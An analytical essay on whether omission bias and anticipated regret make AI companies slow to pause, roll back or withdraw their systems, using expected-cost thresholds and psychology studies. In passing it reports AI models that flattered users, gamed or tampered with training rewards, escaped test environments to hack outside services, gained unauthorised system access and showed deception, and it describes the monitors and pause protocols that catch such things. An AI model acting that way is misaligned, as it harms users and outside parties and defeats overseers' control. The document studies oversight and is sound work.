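# Omission bias and anticipated regret in decisions to pause or roll back AI systems

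## What it means to pause or roll back an AI system, and when it pays

An AI company that suspects a fault in one of its systems can stop the system or let it run. Stopping it does some harm whether or not the fault exists. Letting it run does no harm if the suspicion is mistaken, but may do a great deal if it is right. Psychologists have found that people often weigh harms caused by their actions differently from harms that result from their inaction. The question here is whether the people who run AI companies do the same when deciding whether to stop their own systems. Answering it requires knowing what these decisions look like and what someone who weighed all the harms by the same standard would choose.

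### Ways of holding a system back

In AI, a model is the trained program behind a product such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. A company trains the model, tests it and releases it to users, and can stop at any of these stages. "Halt" is the general word for stopping a system in training or in use, and it covers pauses, rollbacks and withdrawals.

A *pause* is a temporary stop that the company expects to end once the system or its surroundings meet stated conditions. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a set of safety tests stops certain work and resumes it only after reaching certain safety thresholds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an actual pause, in which the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research environments.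 Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards.

A *rollback* replaces a released version with an earlier one. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an updated GPT-4o began to flatter users and feed their doubts and anger (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). Engineers also use the word for training runs. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model that had started to game its rewards, and returned to a copy saved before this began (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

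A *withdrawal* takes a released system out of use altogether. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer because a US government order had barred all foreign nationals from using them (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Access was back by 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

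*Withholding* means not releasing a finished system. It doesn't count as a "halt" because users lose nothing they already had. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model showed high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions. For open-weight models, withholding is the last chance to stop, because anyone can download a released model and run it on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall the copies. When OpenAI delayed such a release in July 2025, its researcher Aidan Clark explained, "This one can't be deprecated" (*OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, The Decoder, 2025).

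Whether software or people halt an AI system depends largely on the size of the halt, and software triggers the smallest ones. When a model tries to break out of a test environment, Anthropic's classifier, a program that sorts the model's actions into acceptable and suspect, blocks the attempt, ends the task and alerts a human. OpenAI relies on staff to pause larger activities. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams receive a page. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI's own wording leaves the pausing to people, although *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described it as automatic.

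Senior managers presumably make the decisions about a whole product, though the companies do not always name who decided. OpenAI wrote only that "we decided to launch the model" about the release of the faulty GPT-4o update. The order can also come from outside the company. Anthropic received the directive on Fable 5 at 5:21 p.m. and cut off its customers that evening.

### What each choice can cost

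When a company halts a released system, its users are the first to lose. Anthropic said it had deployed the withdrawn model to hundreds of millions of people. Some customers were using the company's models to defend themselves against attackers. More than a hundred technology and security executives wrote to the US government that the ban had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, argued there that security teams have limited time to repair their systems before attackers make full use of the most advanced models, and that the restriction shortened it. Safety can therefore be a reason to keep a system running as well as a reason to halt it. OpenAI's pause seems to have interrupted safety research too, since the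 company prioritized that research when it moved paused work into more secure environments.

The pause also cost money. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total, and the available figures measure related costs rather than the cost of two weeks without training. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported outside estimates of $4 million to $15 million for the computing power that OpenAI used to investigate a security breach by its own models. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

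A company that stops may also lose ground to rivals who carry on. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's new precautions could put it on a different release schedule from Anthropic's while both prepare to go public, and Nolan noted the risk that customers defect to a competitor's more capable model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that his company has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission, though he is describing his own firm. The size of the loss depends on what rivals do. Under the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, when one developer discovers a dangerous capability, the others also stop related work, so each loses less ground than it would by pausing alone.

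Letting a faulty system run, on the other hand, can harm users or enable misuse. The GPT-4o update validated doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour raises concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model that found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a working attack, a skill equally useful to defenders and criminals.

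The third harm, loss of control, can occur without a malicious user. Forlini reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests.

A fault in training can cause harm later. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which a model could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other companies' simulated systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's released models did nothing as severe in the same simulations. Faulty environments would make up a smaller share of an ordinary training run, so the experiment does not measure the harm from any one of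 them. But it suggests that a company that lets a flawed run continue may be building the flaw into its product.

### When pausing is the cheaper choice

Suppose a warning signal appears, such as a strange log entry or a cluster of complaints, and the company cannot yet tell whether there is a real fault behind it. Let *p* be the probability, given the warning, that a harmful fault is present. If the company continues, the loss is *H* = 100 units if there is a fault and zero if there is not. Pausing prevents the harm but causes a loss of *C* = 4 units in either case. These numbers keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for any real system.

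| | Fault is real (probability *p*) | No fault (probability 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | 0 |
| Pause | 4 | 4 |

The expected cost of a choice is the cost of each outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. For continuing that is 100 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*), or 100*p*. For pausing it is 4, whatever *p* may be. Pausing is therefore cheaper when 100*p* is greater than 4, that is, when

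*p* > *C*/*H* = 4/100 = 4 per cent.

The *neutral threshold* is the probability of a harmful fault above which halting the system causes less expected harm than continuing, with all harms weighed equally. At a probability of 1 per cent, the expected harm from continuing is 1 unit and the company should let the system run, but at 10 per cent it is 10 units and the company should pause.

Either choice can be wrong. A *false alarm* means pausing a safe system, which loses 4 units. A *missed harm* means continuing to run an unsafe system, which loses 100 units, or 96 more than pausing it would have. One missed harm is therefore as bad as 24 false alarms, which is why the threshold is so low.

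It also means that a company following the rule will usually find, after pausing, that nothing was wrong. If 25 warnings each have a 4 per cent chance of being real, on average one will be. Pausing for all 25 loses 100 units, and so does ignoring them all and suffering the one harm. If the chance is 5 per cent, pausing is the better policy, even though on average 19 pauses in 20 will be false alarms. An outsider may think the company nervous, although every pause was right given what it knew.

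Both errors occur in practice. OpenAI warned users of Astra that its safety checks would occasionally stop legitimate work, including work on cyber defence. At Anthropic, human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings about training environments as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in use too long. Companies sometimes act on a probability well short of certainty. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* only that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in Astra, and it extended its monitoring of the model on that basis. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra did reach that level.

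The example assumes that a pause prevents all of the harm, which is rarely true. OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong and on Monday began a rollback that took about 24 hours, so people were using the faulty version for days. If a pause can prevent only half of the harm, it saves 50 units instead of 100, and the threshold rises to 8 per cent. The loss from pausing also varies. Anthropic reported that it stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July 2026, the day it began reviewing the records. It later paused some of its training for weeks, and stopping for a few hours to check a log surely causes a smaller loss than that. A company may therefore have good reason to use a low threshold for a short pause and a much higher one for a withdrawal.

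### What it would mean to weigh the harms differently

A decision-maker might accept every number in the table but feel that the 4 units lost by pausing are worse than they look, because pausing is something she would have done to her users. If she counts each of those units as three, her *action weight* is 3, the factor by which she inflates the losses from halting because halting is an act. She then pauses only when 100*p* is greater than 12, so her threshold is 12 per cent. At a probability of 8 per cent she lets the system run and accepts an expected loss of 8 units, although she would lose only 4 by pausing.

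Someone who sees keeping the system in service as the act will inflate the 100 units instead. The same factor of three then lowers the threshold to 4/300, or about 1.3 per cent, so this person pauses too readily. The arithmetic does not determine which option counts as the act.

A company may be reluctant to halt because it is biased or because halting has a high true cost, and an observer cannot tell which from its choices alone. This is because only the product of action weight and true cost affects the threshold. A company that pauses at 12 per cent and not before may have an action weight of 3 and a true cost of 4, or no bias and a true cost of 12.

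Anthropic's objection to the withdrawal of Fable 5 shows how a developer could honestly be reluctant to withdraw a model. The company argued that the evidence was thin, since the government had described to it only a narrow way around the model's safeguards (a low *p*). It also argued that removing the model prevented little harm, because other public models could find the same software flaws (a low *H*), and that many people would lose the product (a high *C*). If those points are correct, weighing the expected losses from each choice equally favors leaving the model in service. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in making these points, and the government's letter didn't give enough detail about its concern to check them.

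Self-interest can also raise the threshold. A company that bears the whole cost of a pause but only half of the harm from a fault will wait until *p* passes 8 per cent. This may be a worse failing than a psychological bias, but it has different remedies. Detecting the bias would require holding the costs and probabilities fixed, changing only whether the harm follows from acting or from not acting, and checking whether the choice changes.

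Omission bias and anticipated regret may both make people reluctant to pause or roll back an AI system. *Omission bias* is the tendency to treat harm from an act, or commission, as worse than equal harm from an omission. Feldman, Kutscher and Yay (2020), in *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making*, also define it more broadly as a preference for omissions whenever a bad outcome is possible. *Anticipated regret* is the regret a person expects to feel if a choice turns out worse than the alternative. It can favour leaving a system alone because people often regret a bad outcome more when they acted than when they did nothing.

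## Omission bias: harm from acting weighed against harm from not acting

People can show omission bias both when they judge others' actions and when they choose their own. Suppose one engineer shuts down a service and another leaves a faulty one running, and customers lose the same amount of work in each case. A manager who blames the first engineer more is judging harm that has already happened. An engineer who leaves the next faulty service running because she doesn't want to be the one who broke it is choosing before she knows the outcome. Feldman and colleagues use "omission bias" only for the choice and call the harsher blame the "action principle of harm", but many other psychologists use one name for both. The difference matters here because a company's threshold for halting a system depends on choices, while some of the best-known experiments measure blame.

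Preferring the omission is not a bias if the act and the omission differ in a relevant way. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, point out that people who do harm by acting usually know more about the consequences and intend them more than people who let harm happen, in which case blaming them more is reasonable. To test for bias, an experimenter has to hold knowledge, intention and outcome constant and see whether the preference remains. Even then, calling the preference a bias assumes that only consequences matter. The handbook chapter *Are Moral Judgments Rational?* (2025) makes this assumption openly, since its standard of rational moral judgment is utilitarianism, the view that the best choice is the one with the best consequences. Some philosophers reject that standard and hold that doing harm is worse in itself than allowing it.

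### The founding experiments

In the best-known experiment on choices, people hesitated to vaccinate an imaginary child if the vaccine itself could kill, even when it was much less likely to kill than the disease (Ritov and Baron 2012, *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, a reprint of their 1990 paper). *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov 1994) describes one version in which participants imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some of the children who received it. Participants gave the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still vaccinate their child.

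Someone who cared only about the child's survival would accept any vaccine death rate below 10 in 10,000. Most people answered well below 9. Among those who showed this reluctance, the average was about 5, so a typical member of the group would refuse a vaccine that killed 6 children in 10,000 and leave the child exposed to a disease that killed 10. Some would accept no risk from the vaccine.

Participants were much more reluctant to vaccinate when told that the vaccine was dangerous only to a "risk group" and that no test could show whether their child belonged to it, although the overall risk stayed the same. They were much less reluctant when told that the children the vaccine would kill would have died of flu anyway.

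Spranca and colleagues studied judgments using a story about a tennis match. John, a club player, is about to play the champion Ivan Lendl in a final. He knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the club's house salad dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, Lendl orders it unprompted and John says nothing, although he realises that a warning would stop Lendl from eating it. In both endings, Lendl gets a stomach ache and John wins.

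Fifty-seven students at the University of Pennsylvania read the endings side by side and rated John's immorality on a 100-point scale. Thirty-seven, or 65 per cent, rated the silence as less bad than the recommendation, and only one rated it as worse. In a second story, a witness to a car accident either lies to the police or keeps quiet, and an innocent driver pays a fine. In this case, 68 per cent judged the silence less bad. Students who rated the act and the silence differently rated the act 28 points worse on average, though for a few of them the gap was a single point.

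The same researchers also asked 48 people to rate options they might choose themselves. In one version of the scenario, an infection carries a 20 per cent chance of permanent brain damage, and a treatment removes that risk but has a 15 per cent chance of causing the same damage. The other version swaps the two percentages. Participants rated both options from the position of a doctor, a patient and a public health official. Across the two versions, doing nothing scored 16 points higher than treating, on a scale from −100 to 100.

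That gap rarely reversed anyone's preference. People rated doing nothing above a safer treatment in 13 per cent of the comparisons, and rated treatment above a safer policy of doing nothing in 2 per cent. One participant who preferred to do nothing explained that with the treatment "the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred".

### How well the finding has held up

Each student in the tennis experiment saw all the endings together, so critics wondered whether comparing them had produced the effect. To test this, Jamison, Yay and Feldman showed each of 313 American online workers only one ending of each story (*Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, 2020). They also preregistered the experiment, publishing their plan before collecting the data.

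Participants who read that John had recommended the dressing still judged him more immoral than those who read that he had kept silent, by 0.45 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings spread around their average). The difference for the witness was 0.47. Participants also awarded more compensation to victims of an act than to victims of an omission, by 0.53 standard deviations in John's case and 0.40 in the witness's.

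The pattern reversed for regret, with participants attributing slightly more to the person who had kept silent, by 0.18 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.26 in the other. Jamison and colleagues had expected the action effect, the usual pattern of greater regret after acting. They suggest that participants may have pictured John regretting that he had not done more to win. Alternatively, participants who condemned the active wrongdoer may have refused to credit him with any remorse. Both explanations fit a man who harms a rival on purpose better than an executive who makes an honest mistake, so the result is weak evidence about the regret an executive would expect. It is still a reason not to assume that blame and regret always go together.

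Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, pooled 49 effects from 21 samples in earlier studies in a preregistered meta-analysis. They found an overall effect of *g* = 0.45, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.14 to 0.77. Like the figures above, *g* is a difference between averages divided by a standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.45 means that the average rating of a harmful act is harsher than about 67 per cent of the ratings of the matching omission. At the ends of the interval, the share would be 56 per cent and 78 per cent. The bias is probably real, but its average size could be anything from slight to large.

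The effect was weaker for decisions than for morality and blame, which makes it harder to apply to executives. Yeung and colleagues also found mixed signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive findings and not null results, although the effect persisted after most corrections for it. They had too few studies to say with confidence what strengthens or weakens the bias. They found some indication that it depends on whether a person's role makes her responsible for the outcome, and on whether she is deciding for herself or for others.

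### Why people treat harmful acts as worse

People do not seem to see a harm as more severe because an action caused it. In *No Evidence that Omission and Confirmation Biases Affect the Perception and Recall*, Jiménez, Tehrani and Mesoudi found that people rated the same symptoms as equally severe whether a vaccine or a disease had caused them. Omission bias probably comes from how people see the person responsible.

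People who judge a harmful omission less bad than a harmful act may think that someone who acts has caused more of the harm. Among the students who judged John's silence less bad, 26 gave clear answers to questions about causation, and 22 of these said that he had played a greater causal role when he recommended the dressing and that this justified their ratings. One wrote that the silent John "doesn't plant the seed" but "just lets it grow". In later experiments by Spranca and colleagues, participants often judged a person less harshly if the same harm would have happened in that person's absence. This is a poor excuse for an executive who has been warned about an AI model. The model would keep running in her absence, but she is present and can prevent the harm.

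The students may have been defending ratings they had already given, so their explanations don't prove that beliefs about causation came first. Jamison and colleagues measured perceived causation on a numerical scale and found smaller gaps between acts and omissions, of 0.27 and 0.21 standard deviations. However, they asked whether John "understood that his behavior would affect Ivan", which sounds more like a question about knowledge than causation.

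Perceived intention also seems to matter. Jamison and colleagues' participants thought that the person who acted had intended the harm more, by 0.28 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.58 in the story of the witness. But some omission bias remains when people see the intention as the same. Spranca and colleagues rewrote the tennis story so that John was about to recommend the dressing when Lendl ordered it himself. Of the 33 participants who agreed that John's intention was the same in both endings, 10 (30 per cent) still judged the recommendation worse, and none judged the silence worse. In the original experiment, 65 per cent had judged the recommendation worse, so suspicions about intention may explain some of that effect, although the researchers had changed other details too.

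Responses to a story about a runaway train support the same conclusion. A mechanic can switch the train between a track where two men are working and a track where three are. If people simply see more intention in acts than in omissions, they should condemn him more for switching the train towards three men than for letting it go there, and praise him more for switching it towards two. Twelve participants' rankings showed the extra condemnation without the matching praise, and only one participant's showed the opposite pattern.

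Doubts about intention cannot explain why people choose omissions for themselves, since they know what they intend. DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011) make this point in *The omission strategy* and propose that people choose omissions to avoid punishment. They tested this with an online game in which one player, the owner, received a dollar and another, the taker, had 15 seconds to take either 10 or 90 cents of it. If the taker let the time run out, she received 85 cents and the owner was left with nothing, so both players were worse off than if she had taken 90 cents.

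When nobody could punish the takers, 28 per cent let the time run out, which gave them 85 cents. When a third player could fine them up to 30 cents, 51 per cent did. In a second experiment, which added the option of an equal split, the share rose from 21 to 49 per cent. In the first experiment, punishers deducted an average of 14 cents for letting the time run out and 21 cents for taking 90 cents. This advantage disappeared when the researchers changed the rules so that takers could get the 85 cents only by actively choosing it. Few takers chose it, the threat of a fine made no clear difference to how many did, and punishers fined them more than those who took 90 cents.

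The owners, who had lost the money, rated the two selfish options as about equally wrong. If the same holds outside the laboratory, a company that lets a faulty system run can expect more leniency from onlookers than from the people it harms. Even onlookers may not be very lenient, because managers who discuss a warning and agree to continue have usually left a record of their decision, while a player who lets a clock run out can seem to have just been slow.

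Bystanders do sometimes punish omissions. At Monash University's economics laboratory, 210 people played a game in groups of five. Some players could press a red button, which gained them money and cost a victim three times as much. Others could press a green button to restore the victim's money at their own expense. If the harm remained, a bystander could propose fines for those who had caused it and those who had failed to repair it. In one version of the game, two players had to press red before the victim lost anything, and 32 of 37 groups proposed higher fines for acts than for omissions. In the other version, two players had the chance to repair the harm, and 27 of 35 groups proposed higher fines for acts. Still, of the 110 players who had the chance to punish both and proposed any fine, 86 proposed one for an omission at least once.

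The gap between spending on punishing acts and on punishing omissions came mainly from players who thought it fairer to punish acts. Those who thought it equally fair to punish either spent only slightly more on punishing acts. Players answered the fairness questions after the game, so they may have been rationalising what they had done. Still, leniency towards omissions seems to depend partly on which rules people accept, and it may shrink where a rule clearly requires someone to step in.

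DeScioli and colleagues object to the word "bias" and use "omission effect" instead, because choosing an omission can be a sensible way to avoid a penalty. An executive might keep a suspect system running because she would lose her job over a needless pause but probably not over a missed fault. She would be judging her own interests correctly, but the company's threshold for pausing would rise just as it would if she had misjudged the harms. The action weight would then measure how she expects other people to punish her.

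### The dispute over the vaccine studies

The vaccine experiments estimate how much harm from not acting people will accept to avoid a given harm from acting. Setting an action weight requires this estimate, so it matters whether the experiments are sound.

In *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, Connolly and Reb (2003) argue that people do not generally give extra weight to harm from acting when they decide whether to vaccinate. Critics of earlier studies object that working out the highest death rate one would tolerate is an odd and difficult task, and think it better to ask people whether they would vaccinate. When Connolly and Reb asked 103 students and 192 other adults to choose whether to vaccinate, with the two risks balanced, a clear majority of each group chose to vaccinate. Anyone who gave extra weight to harm from acting should have declined. Connolly and Reb also showed how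 faults in the earlier measures could have created a false impression that most people opposed vaccination. In their data, people's intentions depended less on a general preference for action or inaction than on the regret they expected to feel, which led some people to vaccinate and others to refuse.

Baron and Ritov (2004), in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, replied with new data, collected using methods they considered appropriate, and again found the bias. They also found a slight preference for whatever is normal, but it was too small to explain the results. They conceded that some participants were biased towards acting, and that the omission bias seemed to depend largely on whether a person caused harm directly or indirectly, rather than on whether the person acted. They argued that omission bias would be worth worrying about even if only a substantial minority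 of people had it.

The two sets of results are compatible, because a sample can contain a majority who vaccinate and a minority who refuse even a vaccine that is safer than the disease. Connolly and Reb's experiment makes it hard to believe that a typical person gives harm from acting twice the weight of harm from not acting, but a good many people could still do so.

There is some evidence of omission bias outside the laboratory. Asch, Baron and colleagues (1994), in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, surveyed subscribers to a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Of the 103 who replied, 43 had refused the vaccine for their children or said they would. These people were more likely to show omission bias on a set of test questions, even after the researchers controlled for how dangerous respondents thought the vaccine was. However, readers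 of such a magazine are not typical parents, and those who had already refused may have answered the test questions in a way that justified their decision. Sherman, Vallen and colleagues (2021) also found that parents with a stronger omission bias gave vaccination a lower priority. They linked the bias to parents expecting to be morally to blame if the vaccine caused side effects.

### An action weight of 2

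The neutral threshold in the running example is 4 per cent. An action weight changes it in the same way that it changes the answer to the vaccine question. A parent with an action weight of *w* counts each death from the vaccine as *w* deaths. If the disease kills 10 children in 10,000, she vaccinates only when

*w* × vaccine risk < 10 in 10,000,

so the highest vaccine risk she accepts is 10/*w* in 10,000. A parent who stops at 5 has an action weight of 10/5 = 2.

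An executive with the same weight counts the loss from pausing as 8 units instead of 4, so her threshold rises to 8 per cent. If the probability of a fault is 6 per cent, she keeps the system running and accepts an expected loss of 6 units to avoid a loss of 4.

The public radio station WPSU (2015) gives comparable figures from the whooping cough survey. For a flu risk of 10 in 10,000, parents who had vaccinated would tolerate a vaccine risk of 5.4 in 10,000, and those who had not would tolerate 2.4 in 10,000. The table shows the action weight implied by each of these answers and the resulting threshold for the running example.

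| Who answered | Vaccine risk accepted, per 10,000 | Action weight | Threshold for pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person with no bias | 10 | 1 | 4% |
| Parents who vaccinated | 5.4 | 1.9 | 7.4% |
| Reluctant participants in the 1990 experiment | about 5 | 2 | 8% |
| Parents who did not vaccinate | 2.4 | 4.2 | 16.7% |

A weight of 2 is fair for a reluctant person but probably too high for a typical one. The average of 5 in the 1990 experiment excludes participants who were not reluctant. The brain damage story suggests a much lower weight for most people. A person who prefers a 20 per cent risk from doing nothing to a 15 per cent risk from treatment must have an action weight above 20/15, or about 1.3. Participants had that preference in only 13 per cent of the comparisons. A weight of 1.3 would raise the threshold for pausing from 4 per cent to just over 5 per cent.

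An average can also hide large differences between people. If one parent accepts a vaccine risk of 8 and another accepts 2, their average is 5, but their weights are 1.25 and 5. As executives, the first would pause at 5 per cent and the second at 20. A parent who accepts no vaccine risk has an infinite weight, and as an executive would never pause. Such a parent seems more likely to be following a rule, perhaps never to give a child anything that could be fatal, than to have weighed the two harms and found one infinitely worse.

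Baron and Ritov tested whether omission bias arises because people give more weight to the outcomes of acts than to those of omissions. If so, the bias should be stronger when both possible outcomes are losses than when both are gains. In their experiment, 62 students compared how two investors would feel after ending up with the same result, and the bias was equally strong for losses and gains. It is therefore better to treat the extra weight on acts as a summary of people's choices than as a description of how they make them.

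The meta-analysis cannot provide a better estimate of how much extra harm people would accept to avoid acting, because its *g* of 0.45 measures the gap between two sets of ratings relative to the spread of those ratings.

### From survey participants to executives

In the vaccine question, either acting or not acting can kill a child, whereas pausing an AI system interrupts work and loses revenue, and not pausing may allow a harm such as a cyberattack. People may be far more reluctant to cause a child's death than to interrupt a subscription, and in that case the weight for a pause would be well below 2. No experiment described here measured that weight.

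Omission bias may also depend on who bears each harm. Participants were much less reluctant to vaccinate when the people the vaccine killed would have died of flu anyway. When OpenAI rolled back its flattering GPT-4o update, the users who lost the new version were also the people it put at risk, so the vaccine results give little reason to expect omission bias there. They give more reason to expect it when a company considers withdrawing a model because criminals might use it to attack strangers, since customers lose the product and other people get most of the protection.

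Executives may also be readier to act because they decide on behalf of others. Scientific American's *Which Flu Risk Would You Take?* describes a study in which 2,400 people played the part of a patient, a parent, a doctor or a medical director. The flu carried a 10 per cent risk of death and the vaccine a 5 per cent risk. People were more likely to decline the vaccine, the riskier choice, for themselves than for others. According to Patient Care's *Making theoretical avian flu vaccine choices*, the differences between the patients and the other roles were statistically significant. Spranca and colleagues found no such effect. In their brain damage story, the preference for doing nothing was 23 points when participants played a public health official and 11 when they played a doctor, although chance could explain the difference. The flu study is also limited because playing a medical director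 for a few minutes is very different from being one.

Omission bias can reverse in a business setting. Ritov and Baron (1995), in *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias*, gave participants a case about changing a production process. When the decision-maker did not know how things would turn out, participants thought it better to change the process than to leave it alone. But once the decision-maker learned that the rejected option would have done even better, participants judged changing the process to be worse. Managers may see it as their job to change things, and so feel less reluctant to act than a parent asked to sign a consent form. They also know that colleagues and shareholders will judge a pause after seeing its results.

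Baron and Ritov's point about direct causation makes the findings even harder to apply to AI. A pause directly deprives customers of a service, while the harm from continuing is often caused through someone else, such as a criminal who misuses the model. An executive who is averse to causing harm directly would then be slow to pause. But when a model itself breaks into another company's computers during a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the harm from continuing is more direct, and the same aversion could make her quick to pause.

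## Whether leaving a system running counts as an omission

Omission bias makes a company slow to halt a system only if halting is the act and leaving the system running is the omission. Halting a chatbot with millions of users seems clearly to be an act, since somebody has to switch it off. However, a manager who leaves it on is also keeping the status quo and following the default, and people may be attached to either for its own sake. It is also unclear whether a company that runs a system every day is merely failing to act, which affects whether it would be justified in giving the resulting harm less weight.

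### Not acting, keeping the status quo and following the default

The *status quo* is the present state, and the *default* is what happens if nobody decides anything. They differ if, for example, a model's permission to run lapses every Friday unless a manager renews it. The status quo is then a running model and the default is a stopped one, so the manager has to act to keep the model running. In other cases, a manager can act and still end up with the default, for instance by signing an order to keep running a model that would have run anyway.

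Outside the laboratory, people who do nothing usually keep the status quo and get the default. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) describe a study of car insurance in two American states. Drivers in Pennsylvania had a full right to sue by default, and 75 per cent kept it rather than give up part of it for a cheaper policy. Drivers in New Jersey had a limited right by default, and only 20 per cent paid more for the full one. Most people in both states kept what they had, but we can't tell from these figures whether they valued it because they had it or just didn't want to do anything.

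*Status quo bias* is a preference for the current state of affairs, whether or not keeping it requires action. Xiao and colleagues repeated four scenarios from the 1988 paper that introduced the idea, using two preregistered samples of 311 and 316 Americans. Some participants read a neutral list of options, and others read a list in which one option was the current arrangement. In the scenarios about budgets, investments and college jobs, people chose an option more often when it was the current arrangement. The car-colour scenario gave no substantial support for the bias.

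*Status-quo and omission biases* (Ritov and Baron, 1992) tested whether people were attached to the status quo or reluctant to act, using scenarios in which things would change unless someone acted. People preferred not to act, even though this meant giving up the status quo. They also reacted more strongly to bad outcomes caused by an act, whether the act had preserved the status quo or ended it. The preference for the status quo vanished when both options required an act, but people still preferred the omission when both options led to something new. Ritov and Baron concluded that the apparent attachment to the status quo is at least partly a reluctance to act.

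Schweitzer (1994), like Baron and Ritov, found omission bias when neither option preserved the status quo. Unlike them, he also found status quo bias when neither option was an omission. Baron and Ritov later found a separate status quo bias too, when they asked 63 people to rate decisions about a pension fund whose interest rate was about to change. In some versions, staying with the old fund would change the rate the saver earned, and switching to a new fund would keep it the same. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants rated an option about 8 points more advisable when it kept the rate the same. In a parallel scenario about a trade policy and unemployment, the difference was about 7 points. Both biases therefore seem to be real, so managers might still favor keeping a system running even if their company required them to act to continue it.

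The evidence on defaults is less consistent. Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023) repeated a well-known experiment in which the default had affected whether people agreed to receive health information. They found no effect of the default, although more people agreed when the wording was positive. A similar experiment on organ donation also found no default effect. Chandrashekar and colleagues concluded that the effect of a default depends on framing and context. Changing the default may therefore not be enough to change what a company's managers do.

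### The same risk before and after release

The table shows which of a company's options is the act and which keeps the status quo, both for a finished but unreleased system and for one already in use.

| Stage | Option | Act or omission | Status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished but not released | Release | Act | Ends it |
| Finished but not released | Withhold | Omission | Keeps it |
| In use | Continue | Omission | Keeps it |
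| In use | Halt | Act | Ends it |

Omission bias and status quo bias both favour withholding a system before release and leaving it running afterwards. A person with these biases is therefore more tolerant of the same risk after release than before it.

The running example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that keeping the system out of use loses 4 units at either stage. After release, an executive with an action weight of 2 has a threshold of 8 per cent, as before. Before release, the act is releasing the system, so she doubles the 100 units of harm from a fault instead. She then withholds the system when

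2 × 100*p* > 4, or *p* > 2 per cent.

The neutral threshold is 4 per cent in both cases. At any probability between 2 and 8 per cent, she withholds an unreleased system but leaves a released one running. She is therefore wrong to withhold a system at 3 per cent and wrong to let one run at 6 per cent.

Withdrawing a system usually harms users more than withholding it does, so an unbiased company may require stronger evidence to withdraw a system than to withhold it. Omission bias makes this difference in required evidence larger than the difference in harm can explain.

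Legal liability can also widen the gap. Baron and Ritov noted that American law held drug companies liable for harm from compulsory vaccines, even well-made ones, but not for harm from failing to produce vaccines. A company facing similar rules would have a financial reason to withhold a useful product, whatever its managers thought about acts and omissions.

Releasing and halting a product are both acts, but a company's first release starts something new, while a halt reverses an earlier decision. Sepehrinia, Nejat and Baniyaghoub (2023), in *Impact of Actor's Initial State of Engagement in a Course of Action*, tested whether this difference matters. In one pair of stories, both characters already own shares, and one switches to another company while the other keeps the original shares. In a second pair, neither owns shares, and only one invests. In both pairs, each character learns that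 the other choice would have left them $1,200 better off. Other stories dealt with jobs, university courses and parties during the COVID-19 pandemic, and some participants read versions with good outcomes.

The researchers analysed the answers of 162 Iranian volunteers, who compared the two characters' regret, or their joy if things had turned out well. On a five-point scale, 3 meant that both felt the same and higher numbers meant that the one who acted felt more. The average was 3.51 when acting meant changing course and 3.21 when it meant starting something. For regret alone, ratings were clearly above the midpoint when acting meant changing course, by 0.58 standard deviations. When it meant starting something, they were only 0.16 standard deviations above it, which could easily be chance.

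This suggests that an executive might find it harder to halt a system than to release one, though the evidence is limited. The difference appeared in the stories about jobs and courses but not in those about investments and parties, and investments are the closest of the four to a business decision. Also, the characters who made a change always replaced one thing with another of the same kind, which happens in a rollback but not in a withdrawal.

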